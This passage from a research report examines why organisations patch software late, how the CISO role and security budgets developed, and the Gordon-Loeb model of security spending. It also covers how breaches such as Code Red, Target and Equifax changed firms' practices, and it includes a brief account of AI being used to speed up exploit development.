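The typical organisation also had more of these flaws to deal with than in the previous year. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, writes that Qualys analysed more than a billion repair records for the study, and describes defenders as working harder while falling behind. Qualys sells tools for finding and fixing flaws, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

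CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that software flaws have overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way into an organisation, ranking first for the first time in the nearly 20 years of Verizon's report. Verizon's researchers blamed the patching backlog more than AI, although they expected new AI models to make matters worse.

### Deadlines for the US government

The flaws Verizon counted come from a public list kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In 2019, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems within 15 days. In November 2021, it created the list and set new deadlines for fixing the flaws on it, generally two weeks for new flaws and six months for those from before 2021. The 2021 order prioritized flaws by whether somebody was already using them rather than by how severe they might be in theory.

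CISA reported in 2023 that federal bodies fixed listed flaws about nine days faster on average than unlisted ones, and more than a month faster on internet-facing systems. The deadlines may have helped, but they cannot explain the whole difference, because flaws are listed when attackers are using them, and a sensible administrator would hurry to fix those anyway.

Private companies can use the same list for free, and nobody fines them for ignoring it. Verizon's figures suggest that the list alone has not led to prompt repair outside government. They don't show how much worse repair would be without the list, when companies would have even less help deciding what to fix first.

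### Why firms wait

A patch can break other software that relies on the code it changes, and the risk is greatest where a company wrote its own programs around an old version. Rescorla thought it reasonable for some administrators to wait until an attack existed, since suppliers sometimes ship faulty patches. The OpenSSL team had to replace its first patch within ten days because that patch gave attackers an easy way to crash the server.

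Many companies also don't know what software they run. In 2017 Equifax, the American credit agency, patched the systems it knew about but missed one old application. Short staffing is the other common reason for late patching, and it worsens the others because testing updates and keeping an inventory both take staff time.

Murphy and Stone also argue that neglect could seem a reasonable risk for "trailing-edge organizations", their term for companies that run old software with few security staff. Before AI, an attack took skilled people at almost every step. Vulnerable companies far outnumbered capable attackers, so an obscure firm had a good chance of escaping notice.

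Suppose a firm is deciding whether to install a new patch now or wait two weeks while other users discover its faults. The firm believes that the patch has a 2% chance of breaking its ordering system, which would cost $50,000. Waiting lowers that chance to 0.5%, which saves an expected $750. If the chance of an attack through the unpatched flaw is 1 in 10,000 per day and an attack would cost $500,000, two weeks of exposure costs an expected $700, so waiting leaves the firm $50 better off on average. If attacks become ten times as likely, the same delay costs an expected $7,000.

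This calculation leaves out the firm's customers. If an attack would also cost customers $500,000 in fraud and wasted time, waiting was a mistake overall even at the lower rate of attack, although the firm would still save money. Delay can therefore be rational for a company even when it is wasteful for society. In practice, few managers can estimate the probabilities, and Murphy and Stone think that many companies already underrate the risk.

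They expect AI to undermine the bet in two ways. It makes each attack cheaper, so small targets become worth attacking, and it shortens the time needed to turn a published patch into a working attack. One of the two authors had built working attacks for several serious flaws within hours, using the public descriptions, the history of changes to the code and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that is now more than two years old.

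Defenders can also use AI, both to write patches and to track which software each machine runs. Murphy and Stone doubt that AI-written patches will do much for companies that patch late, because suppliers already produce most patches in time and the delay comes afterwards. An automatic inventory would help more, but each company has to fit it to its own systems, and a company that starts only after an attack may need years. If many companies start at once, they will also compete for the same scarce specialists. The argument is a forecast, and its weakest part is the claim that a shortage of attackers protected most firms, which Murphy and Stone infer from how many weak targets went unharmed.

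### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In 2024, researchers found several bugs in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, but the bugs went unfixed because nobody could see a way to exploit them. Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that in 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to build working attacks from those bugs, revealing a way into much of the web.

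One of the two flaws arose when PHP hit its memory limit during a request while it was preparing data. PHP could then leave the data half-prepared and later treat it as valid, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Under the right conditions, an attacker could run code on the server without logging in.

The supplier was short of people. A small group of volunteers and paid contractors handles PHP's security reports, one of them explained a week before the release (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). A lack of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus had delayed work on one of the flaws for months, and the project then had to bring its release forward because the flaws' identification numbers leaked (EconoTimes, 2026, *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak*).

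The patches came out on 21 October. The first known attempts to exploit the flaws date from 17 October, and large-scale activity began shortly after the release, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). OpenAI maintained that AI had found the problem before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*), but attackers also knew about it by the time most users could patch. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. There is no public evidence that they used AI.

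Administrators had about six months to install the patch before the Slammer worm appeared, and 45 days before Slapper. If the number of unpatched systems halves every 30 days, about 35% would still be exposed after 45 days. In the PHP case, attacks began four days before the patch was released, when nearly every affected server was still vulnerable. Attacks on flaws with no available patch long predate AI, so these three cases do not establish a trend. But they show that a company gains little from cutting its patching time from 40 days to 20 if attacks begin in the first week.

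The feared wave of break-ins did not come. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described the situation in late October, and by December Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Whittaker credits months of quiet preparation, when the largest hosting companies received the fixes early, and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Giving large hosts early access protects many sites at once, much as Verio's customers were safer in 2002 because one company did the work for all of them.

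Everyone else faced familiar problems. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that some operators spent release day working out whether they used PHP at all. Those on version 8.1 or older had no official patch, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, and had to upgrade to a newer version first, which required testing. On 19 November, PHP released patches for seven more critical flaws, one of them to complete an October fix (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Even administrators who had patched on the first day had to patch again. When OpenSSL needed a second patch in 2002, most of those who had installed the first did not install the second.

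## Dedicated security budgets and the executives who hold them

Companies often patch late because they are short of staff, and they can hire more only if someone budgets for it. A dedicated security budget is a separate budget line for security, managed by a named person who is accountable for it. In larger companies that person is often the chief information security officer (CISO).

Many companies spend money on security without a dedicated budget for it. If the IT department buys firewalls out of its general funds, the company may be well protected, but security purchases compete with new laptops for the same money, and nobody can say how much the company spends on security. Heavy spending in the year after a break-in counts as a dedicated budget only if the funding continues once the alarm has passed. Some companies appoint a CISO who must ask another department to pay for everything,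 which is symbolic adoption if they created the post mainly to reassure customers or a regulator.

### The first CISO

In June 1994 the American bank Citicorp discovered that hackers had broken into its systems. SecurityWeek recounts that the bank did not announce the theft, which became public only when the FBI sought to extradite the main suspect, Vladimir Levin, from Britain. By then rumours were circulating on Wall Street. Steve Katz, who ran information security at a rival bank, Morgan Guaranty, had heard them when a recruiter offered him a job as Citicorp's chief information security officer, a title that, according to Katz, nobody had used before.

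Steve Katz probably became the first chief information security officer in 1995. Morgan (2020), in *Backstory of the World's First Chief Information Security Officer*, traces the role to 1994, but ISC2's *First CISO Steve Katz Passes Away* (2023) dates the recruiter's call to early 1995, and SC Media's *Listen* also dates his appointment to that year. The slides for his 1997 talk, *Data Classification, Controls & Encryption*, include his title and the name of a Citicorp Information Security Office, so the post and a department existed by then.

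Katz had already run security at Morgan Guaranty before the first known use of the title in 1995, so Citicorp was not the first company to put somebody in charge of security. The evidence about money is weaker. Katz recalled in 2020 that his new bosses had offered him a "blank check" because of the hack. That was emergency spending, though the office's survival until 1997 suggests that Citicorp made the funding permanent.

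### New York's rule

The New York Department of Financial Services' *Cybersecurity Requirements for Financial Services Companies* took effect on 1 March 2017, about 22 years after Katz's appointment. It requires banks, insurers and other firms that the department regulates to put a qualified person in charge of their security programme and have that person report to the board. American health privacy rules had required hospitals and health insurers to name a security official since the early 2000s, but New York's rule used the title of CISO and applied to much of the American financial industry.

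Some firms objected to the draft because they thought it would force them to hire a dedicated CISO, according to the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel's *NYDFS Revises Its Proposed Cybersecurity Regulation*. The department clarified the wording, and the final rule lets a firm use an employee of an affiliate or an outside provider as its CISO. As first adopted, the rule exempted firms with fewer than ten employees in the state from naming a CISO. The rule sets no minimum budget, so a firm can comply while giving its CISO very little to spend.

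### How many firms have somebody in charge

Surveys of CISOs can't show how common the role is, because only CISOs answer them. The nearest thing to a repeated, random-sample measurement is a question in the British government's breaches survey about whether a board member has explicit responsibility for cyber security. In late 2025, DSIT found such a board member at 29% of micro businesses, 37% of small ones, 52% of medium ones (50 to 249 staff) and 68% of large ones. The sample included only 296 medium businesses, so 52% is too close to half to conclude that most medium businesses have one. The share also varies by industry, from 54% in finance and insurance to 17% in transport and storage.

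The overall figure fell from 38% in 2021 to 27% in the survey published in 2025, then recovered to 31%. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Government publishes the 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey* suggests that boards may have come to treat security as the responsibility of all their members, in which case some of the decline would not reflect neglect. The survey question is also an imperfect measure of whether a business has a CISO, because many CISOs do not sit on the board and some small businesses have no formal board.

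Cost is an obvious reason for the gap between large and small firms. The *2026 CISO Salary Report* (Townsend, 2026) puts the median American CISO's total pay in 2026 at $397,000. A business with nine employees cannot pay that, but it can buy some of the same expertise from an outside provider, which a count of CISOs would miss. In the British survey, 44% of micro businesses had an outside cyber security provider, up from 39% a year earlier.

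### What firms spend

The most widely quoted budget figures come from an annual survey by IANS, a security research company, and Artico Search, which recruits security executives. IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) surveyed 587 CISOs, whose companies spent an average of 0.69% of revenue on security. Security's average share of IT spending rose from 8.6% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2024, then fell to 10.9% in 2025. Security budgets grew by an average of 17% in 2022 but only 4% in 2025.

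Growth in 2026 was much the same, with an average of 5% and a median of zero, according to *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* (Hinton, 2026). The median was zero because 45% of budgets stayed flat and another 10% shrank. With any inflation, a flat budget buys less than it did the year before. Venture-backed companies raised the average with growth of 14%, while budgets at government bodies and nonprofits grew 1%. When asked where additional money would go, 69% of CISOs chose AI, more than chose any other priority, though they could pick several.

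Security's share of IT spending is a poor measure because it can fall even when a company hasn't cut its security budget. If a company spends $10 million on IT, including $1 million on security, and then adds $2.5 million of computing power for AI, security's share drops from 10% to 8%. IANS similarly attributes the fall in 2025 to spending on AI and cloud services, which raised IT budgets faster than security budgets.

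The choice of respondents matters even more. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports a benchmark from RH-ISAC, a security group for retail and hospitality companies, in which security averaged 5.8% of the IT budget and 0.75% of revenue. By the first measure, these companies spend about half as much as those in the IANS survey, and by the second, slightly more. The benchmark's averages also seem inconsistent. IT spending was 3.9% of revenue, so security spending of 0.75% of revenue would be about 19% of the IT budget, not 5.8%. Perhaps some companies keep security outside the IT budget, or different companies answered each question.

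Two editions of the IANS survey give different figures for security's share of IT budgets in 2024. The 2024 edition, based on more than 750 CISOs, put it at 13.2% (Security Magazine's *New research shows 12% of CISOs faced budget declines in 2024* (2024)), while the next edition put it at 11.9%. This 1.3-point difference is larger than the one-point fall that IANS reported for 2025, so the fall may not be real.

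### How much a firm should spend

None of these averages tells a company what it ought to spend. The best-known attempt to work that out is a model by two University of Maryland accounting scholars, Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They consider a firm with one set of information to protect, such as a customer list, and some basic security already in place. The model has four parts:

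- v, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more.
- L is the loss from a breach, multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks.
- z is the additional spending.
- S(z) is the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending.

Without additional spending the expected loss is vL. The firm should choose the z that gives the largest net benefit:

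Net benefit = (v − S(z)) × L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security lowers the probability of a breach, S(z), by less than the one before. The firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

Suppose an attack is certain, a breach would cost $1 million and v is 0.65, so the expected loss is $650,000. Suppose also that spending reduces the probability of a breach like this:

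S(z) = 0.65 / (0.00001z + 1)

The first $100,000 then halves the probability, and the second $100,000 brings it down to a third of where it started.

| Additional spending | Probability of a breach | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 65% | $650,000 | $650,000 |
| $100,000 | 32.5% | $325,000 | $425,000 |
| $155,000 | 25.5% | $255,000 | $410,000 |
| $200,000 | 21.7% | $217,000 | $417,000 |
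| $300,000 | 16.3% | $163,000 | $463,000 |

To find the exact optimum, set the saving from the last dollar equal to one dollar:

6.5 / (0.00001z + 1)² = 1

So 0.00001z + 1 is the square root of 6.5, about 2.55, and z is about $155,000. That is 24% of the expected loss. The firm accepts a one-in-four chance of a breach because reducing the risk further would cost more than it would save.

Under the same formula, a firm whose expected loss is $100,000 or less should spend nothing extra, because even the first dollar would save no more than a dollar. Low spending by a small business can therefore be sensible. The firm in the example gains at most $240,000 from security spending, so it could not justify a CISO's salary of $397,000 if it had no other information to protect.

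### The 37% ceiling

In both families of formulas for S(z) that Gordon and Loeb examined, optimal spending never exceeded 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The example belongs to a subset of the first family in which the maximum is 25%. In the second family, protecting very vulnerable information is so expensive that a firm may do best to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016) explains that the mathematicians Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov later extended the ceiling to a much larger class of formulas. The ceiling holds if each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Under that condition, if a fraction s of the original risk remains after optimal spending, that spending is at most −s × ln(s) times the expected loss. That multiplier is largest when s is 1/e,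 where it also equals 1/e.

The ceiling fails if a firm can eliminate a threat completely at a fixed price. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considered formulas in which the risk falls to zero once spending reaches some amount b:

S(z) = v(1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and zero after that

With k just above 2, optimal spending can come close to 50% of the expected loss. Willemson then showed that a slightly altered version, in which the risk never quite reaches zero, meets all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions and has the same optimum. If a technical condition about smoothness is dropped, k can approach 1 and optimal spending can approach 100% of the expected loss. This makes sense because a firm facing an expected loss of $650,000 should be willing to pay $600,000 to remove it entirely. Kjell Hausken had found exceptions earlier, but they departed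 further from the original assumptions.

Fixed costs can also push a firm's best level of security spending above the ceiling. So can catastrophic losses, because Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm cares only about its average outcome, and a firm that one breach could bankrupt would reasonably pay extra to avoid it. The Council of Better Business Bureaus nevertheless recommended the model to small businesses in 2017, according to the University of Maryland's *Lawrence A. Gordon Directory Page*. Small businesses are the most likely to face a fixed cost or a single breach that is large relative to their assets.

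A greater practical difficulty is that firms do not know their own S(z). Gordon and Loeb concede there is no simple way to estimate the probabilities, and Willemson saw no reason to think their formulas described any real system. The model helps explain why a firm should usually spend less than its full expected loss, but a CISO cannot use it to defend a particular figure to the finance department.

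### Losses that fall on others

In the basic model, L includes only the firm's own losses, so it covers harm to customers only to the extent that they sue or leave. Suppose the breach in the example would cost the firm $1 million and its customers another $1 million. The firm still does best by spending $155,000. If it counted both losses, it would spend about $261,000, which would reduce the probability of a breach from 25.5% to 18%. That would leave the firm about $31,000 worse off on average and its customers about $75,000 better off.

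A company can therefore have a dedicated budget, calculate it carefully and still spend less than would be best for society. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) makes the same argument about American companies. A Bank of Canada paper, *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, models another cause of underspending, similar to Anderson's point that buyers cannot tell which suppliers are careful. In that model, either requiring a minimum level of security spending or shifting losses from clients to firms would correct the shortfall.

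### Whether the money and the post reduce harm

Differences in firm size can make it look as though putting someone in charge of security causes breaches. Large British businesses are more than twice as likely as micro businesses to have a board member responsible for security, but 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 42% of micro businesses. Large firms have more staff to deceive and more worth stealing, and they are probably better at noticing attacks.

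Breaches can also lead firms to hire CISOs. Citicorp hired its CISO after it was robbed, so a researcher who matched CISOs with breaches without checking the dates would wrongly count it as a bank that was robbed despite having one. Target and Equifax increased their security spending after their breaches. Breaches at other companies seem to affect budgets less. Among CISOs whose budgets grew in 2026, only 3% cited a major breach in their industry as a reason, while 48% cited greater business or operational risk.

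Other biases make CISOs look more effective than they are. Well-run companies are more likely to appoint a CISO, but they are also more likely to patch promptly and train their staff, so they might have had few breaches anyway. Spending is no more reliable as a measure, since Angst and colleagues found that more security technology was associated with a rising likelihood of a breach in some hospitals.

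Staffing may explain part of that. Only 11% of the CISOs in the 2025 IANS survey thought their teams had enough staff, and an Artico Search partner said many had money for tools but not for the people to make full use of them. CISOs have an interest in saying they need more staff, and Artico Search makes money from recruitment. But the complaint is consistent with what happens in patching, where firms can get most fixes for free and still lack the time to test and install them. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026), based on 355 CISOs at companies with revenue above $1 billion, also describes duties growing faster than resources.

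Following the same firms over time would help establish whether the breach or the appointment came first. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* interviews organisations more than once about their security practices and budget constraints. It still can't rule out that something else, such as a new chief executive, changed both the budget and the number of breaches.

New York's rule offers a partial way around that problem, because the law determined which firms needed a CISO. A researcher could compare firms just above and just below the original ten-employee threshold, before and after 2017. But the smallest firms were also exempt from other requirements, including penetration testing, audit trails and application security, according to the department's *NYDFS 23 NYCRR Part 500 August 2018 Updates to FAQs* (2018). If the larger firms suffered fewer breaches afterwards,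 the cause might be the CISO or any of these other requirements.

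## Breaches and accidents as a driver

A breach drives adoption only if it leads a firm to adopt a safety practice sooner than it otherwise would have. A robbery led Citicorp to hire the first CISO in 1995. If Citicorp would otherwise have created the post in 1998, the robbery brought adoption forward by three years. Researchers can't observe when a firm would have adopted a practice without a breach, so they have to estimate it, usually from similar firms that suffered no breach.

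A breach may lead the victim to change its practices, frighten other firms in the industry into changing theirs, or prompt lawmakers to impose a practice on everyone. Researchers know most about how victims respond, but the response of the other firms matters more for how quickly a practice becomes standard, because they make up most of the industry.

### Microsoft after Code Red and Nimda

The best evidence that harmful events can speed up adoption comes from Microsoft. The company learned of the Code Red worm on 13 July 2001, and within two weeks the worm had infected more than 300,000 Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. A second worm, Nimda, followed in September. Both exploited flaws in IIS, Microsoft's web server software.

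Most of the damage fell on Microsoft's customers, and the company could partly blame them for it. Its spokesman Jim Desler pointed out that businesses with all the recommended patches had escaped Nimda, as eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS* reported. But customers could also leave, which gave Microsoft a commercial reason to worry about their losses. The research firm Gartner advised companies that had caught both worms to "immediately investigate alternatives to IIS" and named two rival products, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001).

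Some Microsoft staff were already pushing for change. The company had set up a small team, the Secure Windows Initiative, in early 2000. In October 2001, before Microsoft stopped work on Windows, the group building .NET, its new programming platform, found worrying security bugs and stopped development to train everyone and look for more. Michael Howard, who did much of the training, describes this in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022). Lipner told DevX in 2002 that between one and two thousand people took part.

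Howard spent two hours in December explaining security flaws to Bill Gates and gave him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which he had just published with David LeBlanc. Gates had read it by the following Monday. Craig Mundie, a senior executive who reported to Gates, then persuaded him to support a company-wide programme covering security, privacy, reliability and business practices. That same month, Lipner's colleagues planned a halt for Windows like the one for .NET, and senior managers approved it. On 20 December, less than two months after Windows XP was released, the security company eEye announced a serious flaw in it, interrupting the holiday of Jim Allchin, the head of Windows (Thurrott, *Programming Windows*).

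On 15 January 2002, Gates sent a memo telling employees to choose security whenever it competed with new features. He mentioned the previous year's viruses, but his main argument was that customers would not use .NET unless they trusted it (full text in The Register, *MS' highest priority must be security*, 2002). In the last week of January, about four people trained the 8,500 who contributed to Windows. Normal work stopped on 1 February. *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002) described a one-month suspension, but *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln* (Abreu, 2002) reported that it took nearly two months and cost at least $100 million. That is about $12,000 per engineer.

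Accounts differ on how much the worms prompted the memo. Desler denied at the time that it responded to any particular attack and said it continued existing work (Reuters' *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security* (2002)). Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted it as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, which fits Desler's account. Lipner told DevX that after the worms, Microsoft first released tools to help customers secure their systems, and that the memo grew largely out of its staff then asking how to get ahead of the problem.

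Lipner's account is more convincing, because he helped run the work and a spokesman had reason to play down the worms. Microsoft would probably have done something without the worms, since the Secure Windows Initiative predated Code Red and the .NET group found its bugs by looking for them. But in 2000 the company had assigned three managers to review Windows, and two years later it stopped the work of 8,500 people. Nothing else in 2001 seems likely to have persuaded management to stop work on that scale.

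Lipner had to win over the executives again in 2004 to make the SDL compulsory. He later called getting their support "surprisingly easy in retrospect" and gave two reasons. Everyone understood what bad things could happen, and the security pushes had achieved enough for his team to claim it could do the job. Only the first reason depends on the attacks. Without a workable plan, frightened executives might have bought some tools and done nothing more.

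The worms of 2001 changed Microsoft quickly, but most other software companies saw the same worms and did not follow for many years. A defined process for analysing designs was still rare among BSIMM's participants in 2018, and the Dutch practitioners named no specific trigger for taking up threat modelling.

### TJX, Target and Equifax

Later breaches at the American companies TJX (discount clothing), Target (general stores) and Equifax (credit records) became standard examples of the cost of poor security. The table gives approximate costs from the companies' own accounts.

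| Company | What attackers took | Cost to the company | Share price | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TJX, January 2007 | At least 45.7 million card numbers | $256 million, as estimated in August 2007 | Little changed over the following months | Better wireless encryption; outside audits every two years for 20 years, under a settlement |
| Target, December 2013 | 40 million card numbers and contact details for up to 70 million people | $292 million, with $90 million of it covered by insurance | Down 2% on the day and more than 10% by early February; above its old level by the end of 2014 | First CISO; new chief executive; $100 million plan for chip cards brought forward |
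| Equifax, September 2017 | Personal records of 147 million people | $1.4 billion by spring 2019 | Down 35% in just over a week; recovered in about two years | New chief executive and CISO; at least $1 billion for security over five years, under a settlement |

TJX, Target and Equifax all made changes after their breaches, though settlements required some of those changes. The size of the loss seems to have mattered. TJX's customers kept shopping there and its investors barely reacted, while the chief executives of Target and Equifax lost their jobs within months. Target's chief executive had also overseen a failing Canadian expansion, so the breach was not the only reason he left.

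Target had passed an assessment against the card industry's security standard that September, and its new detection tool raised alarms during the attack, but its staff did not act on them. Chip cards make stolen numbers less useful to forgers, but they do not fix this failure to respond. Appointing a new CISO addressed it more directly, provided that he had the staff to follow up on warnings.

The effect on other firms is harder to see. Forrester's *The Decade Cyber Went Mainstream* says that Target became a stock example in security vendors' sales presentations. *Sony Hack, Guardrails, and Job Creation* (Mandel, 2014) says that companies were raising their security funding after the attacks on Target, Home Depot, JPMorgan Chase and Sony. Both accounts are impressions, and vendors' use of the Target example did not necessarily lead to sales.

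Home Depot started a project to encrypt card data in its American stores in January 2014, a month after Target announced its breach, and finished in September. Attackers broke in in April, while the work was under way, and took 56 million card numbers. The timing suggests that Target's breach prompted the project, but encrypting the payment systems of some 2,000 stores took most of a year, which was too long to prevent the theft.

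A breach can easily get credit for a change that had other causes, as the TJX case shows. By the end of 2007, about three-quarters of the largest American merchants met the card industry's security standard, far more than a year or two earlier. The breach that TJX announced in January 2007 is one possible explanation. The fines that Visa had introduced a month earlier, for large merchants that failed to comply by late 2007, explain the increase at least as well.

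The 2017 Equifax breach did not make prompt patching normal, even though it was a clear example of the danger of patching late. Attackers got in through a flaw that Equifax had not patched, although a fix had been available for about two months. Verizon's figures for 2025 show that late patching is still common. It might have been worse without the breach, but there is no comparable series from before 2017 to check this against.

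Lawmakers reacted to two of the three breaches within a year. In May 2007, Minnesota made some retailers liable for banks' costs after card breaches, and in 2018 New York extended its cyber security rules to credit agencies.

### What investors do

If breaches were very costly for shareholders, fear of one might be enough to make managers act. Economists measure shareholders' losses with event studies. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, predict the return for the few days around the announcement of a breach, and subtract the prediction from the actual return to get the abnormal return. If the shares were predicted to rise 0.5% but fell 0.5%, the abnormal return is −1%.

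*Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) measures how share prices responded to 167 cybersecurity incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The average abnormal return over three days was between −0.74% and −0.89%, depending on the method. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of roughly $80 million in market value. The earlier results the paper reviews are similar or smaller. Kamiya and colleagues found −0.77% for cyberattacks, and Johnson, Kang and Lawson found −0.37% for data breaches.

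Even the average loss may be due to chance. Share prices swing more than usual around an incident, and the shares of similar companies tend to move together, so standard tests overstate how certain the result is. Once Celeny and colleagues corrected for both problems, the average was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Breaches may still harm shareholders, since a real loss of half a percent could easily go undetected in 167 noisy observations.

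Data breaches were associated with a fall of about 1.3%, while ransomware had no clear effect. The largest estimated fall was for data breaches at healthcare companies, at about 7% in one version of the analysis, but that estimate rests on few incidents and was only just significant at the loosest conventional threshold. The average loss from a data breach was $1.9 billion, far above the median of $105 million, because even a small percentage fall at a giant technology company is a large sum.

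Losses may also take longer to appear. In *Corporate Governance, Social Responsibility, and Data Breaches*, Lending, Minnick and Schorno studied 271 American breaches from 2004 to 2012 and found that the companies' returns over the following year were about 3.5% lower than expected. Banks lost deposits and other companies lost sales. But the study also found that badly governed companies were more likely to suffer a breach, and such companies might have had a poor year anyway.

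Direct costs are just as uneven. Sasha Romanosky's analysis of more than 12,000 incidents, as summarised by Celeny and colleagues, put the average cost at $6 million and the median at $170,000. The median was about what a typical firm spent on IT security in a year. A typical breach therefore costs far less than Equifax's did, and a manager who has been through one may reasonably conclude that it was affordable.

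### Whether victims and their peers spend more

Security budgets are mostly private, so researchers have looked for other signs of spending. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) uses online job advertisements to compare 1,435 American organisations that had a breach with 87,628 that never did, before and after each breach. It controls for differences between organisations, years and seasons.

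After a breach, an organisation became about two percentage points more likely to advertise a cyber security job in a given month. The effect was strongest three months after the breach was announced. Breaches of paper records and other physical data had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the increase simply reflected growth in the breached organisations. Growth was a plausible explanation because, in the raw figures, advertisements for all jobs rose 26% in the six months after a breach, compared with 31% for security jobs.

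Breached organisations also became about two percentage points more likely to advertise jobs for lawyers and public relations staff. Bana and colleagues treat this as the more symbolic response, because it deals with the consequences of a breach without fixing the weakness. That is a little harsh, since a firm that has to notify a million customers needs lawyers. They later estimated that the extra hiring of all three kinds cost the average breached organisation about $62,000 a year in wages, which would hardly pay for one experienced specialist.

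Job advertisements don't count outside contractors or the retraining of existing staff. The true response is probably larger, but it would have to be many times larger to count as a transformation.

When news coverage and online searches about a breach jumped, firms shifted their hiring towards security and away from legal and public relations roles. Firms seem to understand the value of staying out of the news, since researchers cited by Bana and colleagues found that some announce breaches on busy news days. Local governments may respond more than companies do. Celeny and colleagues cite a study by Jensen and Paine in which municipal IT spending rose over the two years after a cyberattack.

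The most relevant study of peers, *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance* (Ashraf, 2022), found that after companies suffered data breaches, their unbreached peers reported fewer serious weaknesses in their internal controls, the checks that keep a company's financial reports reliable. This suggests that boards take notice of breaches at other firms. But the study shows only an association, and controls over accounts are only loosely related to practices such as patching. Hardly any CISOs attributed a budget increase in 2026 to a major breach in their industry, which suggests that the effect is weak.

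### Why most breaches change so little

Most large businesses in the British survey had suffered a breach or attack in the previous year. Many of these were minor, but if even a tenth of them had led the victim to adopt a new practice, large businesses would have adopted every basic practice long ago.

A well-informed manager also learns very little from a breach at another firm. If each of an industry's 200 firms has a 5% chance of a serious breach every year, ten breaches a year are normal, and an eleventh is hardly a reason to revise the estimate. Managers learn more from an event that contradicts what they believed. According to Lipner's slides, Microsoft thought it had done better with Windows XP. The slides then list Code Red, Nimda and the flaw of December 2001. Microsoft's executives had good reason to conclude that their existing approach was failing.

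Attention also fades, even at Microsoft, the company that reacted most strongly. Five years after Gates's memo, Howard warned in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software* that without continual training "skills might fade and urgency might dissipate". In 2023 a group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, quoted Gates's memo in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) and concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos".

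The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have been out of use. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand but stopped in 2021, after the work contributed to a major cloud outage. It had not yet automated the job for that system, and nothing warned staff that the old keys were still valid. Microsoft's response to one accident had made another more likely. Every customer could see the outage, but the old key caused no visible problem until it was stolen.

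Firms also tend to prepare for the attack they have just suffered. After two worms, Microsoft sensibly focused its 2002 halt on flaws in the software it shipped to customers, but reviewing Windows code did little to protect the keys to a cloud service that it built and ran years later. USENIX's *Musings* (2020) goes further and says the halt "didn't work", because administrators still had to install patches constantly, though it acknowledges that the worms slowed down. That standard is too strict, since no company has eliminated flaws from its software.

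Microsoft's competitors learned more than it did from Operation Aurora, a 2009 attack on the systems that companies use to check who is logging in. Google, one of the victims, rebuilt its system to detect credentials it had never issued, and began replacing keys automatically wherever possible. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the other major American cloud providers had also addressed the threat, but that Microsoft had not given enough priority to rebuilding its older systems. Microsoft's consumer login system was more than 20 years old, and changing it was probably harder than designing a new one safely.

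The cases people remember are also a biased sample. The database that Bana and colleagues used lists more than 9,000 American breaches between 2005 and 2019, but most people in the industry could name perhaps a dozen, the ones that were enormous or that changed something. Forrester chose its most important breaches of the 2010s explicitly because they had caused major changes, so its list cannot show how often breaches do so. The job-advertisement study is more informative because it did not select breaches by what happened next. It found a real but small effect.

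### When an event does move firms

The cases suggest three conditions for a large response to a breach or accident. The cause has to be clear, because managers cannot fix a problem they do not understand. A remedy has to be available already, or concern will fade before anyone develops one. And the people who decide whether to adopt the remedy have to bear much of the harm from going without it.

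Microsoft met all three conditions in early 2002. Its engineers knew which kinds of flaw the worms had used, the .NET group had just tested a procedure for finding more, and Gates believed that distrust threatened his most important product. The same conditions held in 2004, and the security pushes had made the remedy more credible. TJX met the first two conditions, but its sales and share price held up, and much of the pressure came from regulators and card companies. Target's executives certainly felt the damage, but the remedy was less clear because the company already owned a tool that had detected the attack.

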